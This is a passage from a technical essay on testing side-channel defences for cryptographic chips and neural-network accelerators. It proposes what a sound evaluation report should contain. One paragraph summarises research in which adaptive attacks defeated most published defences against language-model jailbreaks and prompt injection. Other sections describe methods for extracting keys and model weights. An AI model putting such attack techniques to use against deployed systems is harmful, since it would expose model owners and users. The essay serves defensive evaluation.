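The two trace counts are not directly comparable, because the 2,000 do not include the traces that Bronchain and Standaert used to learn how the chip leaks. Azouaoui and colleagues point out that the attack becomes much harder without the source code or the random numbers during that stage. But anyone can download this code and buy the microcontroller, so a real attacker could have both.

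Bronchain and Standaert conclude that ordinary microcontrollers produce too little noise for masking with so few shares, and that high security would take many more shares. They do not blame a design mistake. A noise-free simulation would have shown that the masking depends on noise, but not whether this chip produced enough.

### Why design knowledge matters even with machine learning

*How to Fool a Black Box Machine Learning Based Side-Channel Security Evaluation*, by Bertrand Van Ouytsel, Bronchain and colleagues, shows how an evaluation can fail when the evaluator uses a neural network instead of studying the design. An evaluator might hope to do this because neural networks can find leaks without being told where to look.

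Researchers simulated a chip that runs two copies of a cipher at once. One copy uses the real key and has masking. The other has no protection and uses a decoy key, which differs from the real one by a value specific to each device. They trained a neural network on 2,000 simulated traces for each of 256 possible values. The network learned the decoy's stronger signal, so it produced the wrong key on a second device with a different decoy.

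An evaluator who knew about the masking could look at the variance instead of the averages, where the decoy leaks. This simple attack recovered the real key from the same traces. Bertrand Van Ouytsel and colleagues admit that such a chip is less realistic than ANSSI's, and that training on devices with several different decoys can help. The example still matters for defences that disguise a neural network's traces, because an attack program may learn the disguise while the real signal remains exploitable.

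### The efficient attacker

Worst-case evaluation usually lets an attacker prepare without limit. In *Profiling Side-Channel Analysis in the Efficient Attacker Framework*, Picek, Heuser and colleagues instead look for the smallest number of training traces with which an attack can still break the target, while requiring the attacker to use those traces as well as possible.

Counting the training traces an attack needs separates attacks that would otherwise look equally good. If two methods both recover a secret from 3 traces, but one needs 4,000 training traces and the other a million, the first is a greater threat to anyone whose device is hard to measure. The count is also useful to a designer who can limit the attacker's preparation, for example by making it difficult to load known weights onto a purchased device.

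The number of training traces an attacker needs depends on the attack methods available and can only fall as they improve, so a designer should not treat it as a safe minimum. If the evaluator ran the same test with noise-free traces, the count would show how much the attacker has to learn about the defence itself, apart from learning to ignore noise.

### Adaptive attackers in machine learning

Researchers who study adversarial examples take a similar view of what a strong test requires, and they commonly give the attacker white-box access to the model. This is comparable to noise-free traces because the attacker calculates exact values instead of estimating them.

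A test can give the attacker exact values and still fail to show whether a defence works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from one 2018 conference that claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied mainly on disrupting the gradients, the calculations an attacker uses to decide how to change an input. New attacks designed to get around this disruption broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The original tests had given the attacker full access but used methods that did not suit the defence.

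Defences for language models have since failed in the same way. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompts that make a model break its rules or follow a stranger's instructions. For most of these defences, the original papers reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adjusted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

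Side-channel researchers have less experience with this rule, but defences in their field have failed in similar ways. An attack broke MACPruning by using the defence's own branching, and NeurObfuscator was much weaker against an attacker who had trained on disguised networks.

### What official bodies and vendors require for AI models

The cryptographic standards do not directly cover a neural network's weights. The ISO/IEC definition of the secrets to protect gives examples such as keys, passwords and PINs, and the tests cover only cryptographic operations that use keys. A camera with a certified encryption chip could therefore keep the model file's key safe and still leak the decrypted weights when its accelerator multiplies them. Under the standard, evaluators are also to assess application-specific threats, such as traffic analysis, separately.

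Rules written for AI mostly describe the attacker by type. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research institute RAND, sets out five security levels, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. It lists side channels among the ways to steal weights. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most capable models to state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, activated in May 2025, also specifies groups of attackers to defend against and leaves out the most sophisticated state programmes.

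Makers of confidential-computing hardware, which protects programs from the owner of the server, exclude many side channels from their threat models. In its guide for SGX, its enclave technology, Intel makes the program's developer responsible for them. AMD's 2020 description of SEV-SNP, which protects whole virtual machines, does not cover attempts to use a machine's memory accesses to work out what it is running. Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its threat model for the H100 graphics processor.

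None of these standards, codes or threat models requires a noise-free test. This is understandable for documents that cover a whole company's security, since a stolen password may be a much greater risk than a probe. But it leaves customers of protected accelerators with no common way to compare side-channel defences.

### What a sound report would contain

A useful report would let another laboratory repeat the test and see which attackers it left out. For a security camera whose chip shuffles the multiplications in each layer, it would contain at least the following:

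- **The leakage model.** The report lists every quantity that the attacker reads. Here these might be the bit changes in the running sum, the duration of each step, and the Hamming weights of the numbers that determine the shuffled order. It also says how well the model predicts real traces from the undefended chip.
- **A noise sweep.** The evaluator repeats the attack with no noise, at several intermediate levels and at the level measured on the device. The measured level needs to be in the report, because later researchers otherwise have to estimate it, as they did for BarraCUDA.
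- **An adaptive attack.** The attacker knows the code and trains on traces from the defended chip. The evaluator first shows that the attack works with the defence switched off, and then says which advantages the attacker needs for it to work with the defence on.
- **A trace budget with a reason.** A camera that processes 30 images a second produces 100,000 traces in less than an hour and 2.6 million in a day. If a thief could keep the camera for a month, a budget of 100,000 would be too small. The report should count training traces separately.
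- **A check on the physical device.** The evaluator runs the strongest attack on real measurements and also looks for leakage that the model left out.

Leakage detection is well suited to that last search because it does not need a leakage model. For example, multiplying any input by a weight of 3 or a weight of 6 gives products with the same Hamming weight. An evaluator can load each weight onto the chip, keep everything else the same and compare the two groups of traces during the multiplication. If the leakage model is complete, the groups should not differ. If they do, the chip leaks something that the noise-free attacker never received, and the evaluator has to add it to the model and repeat the test.
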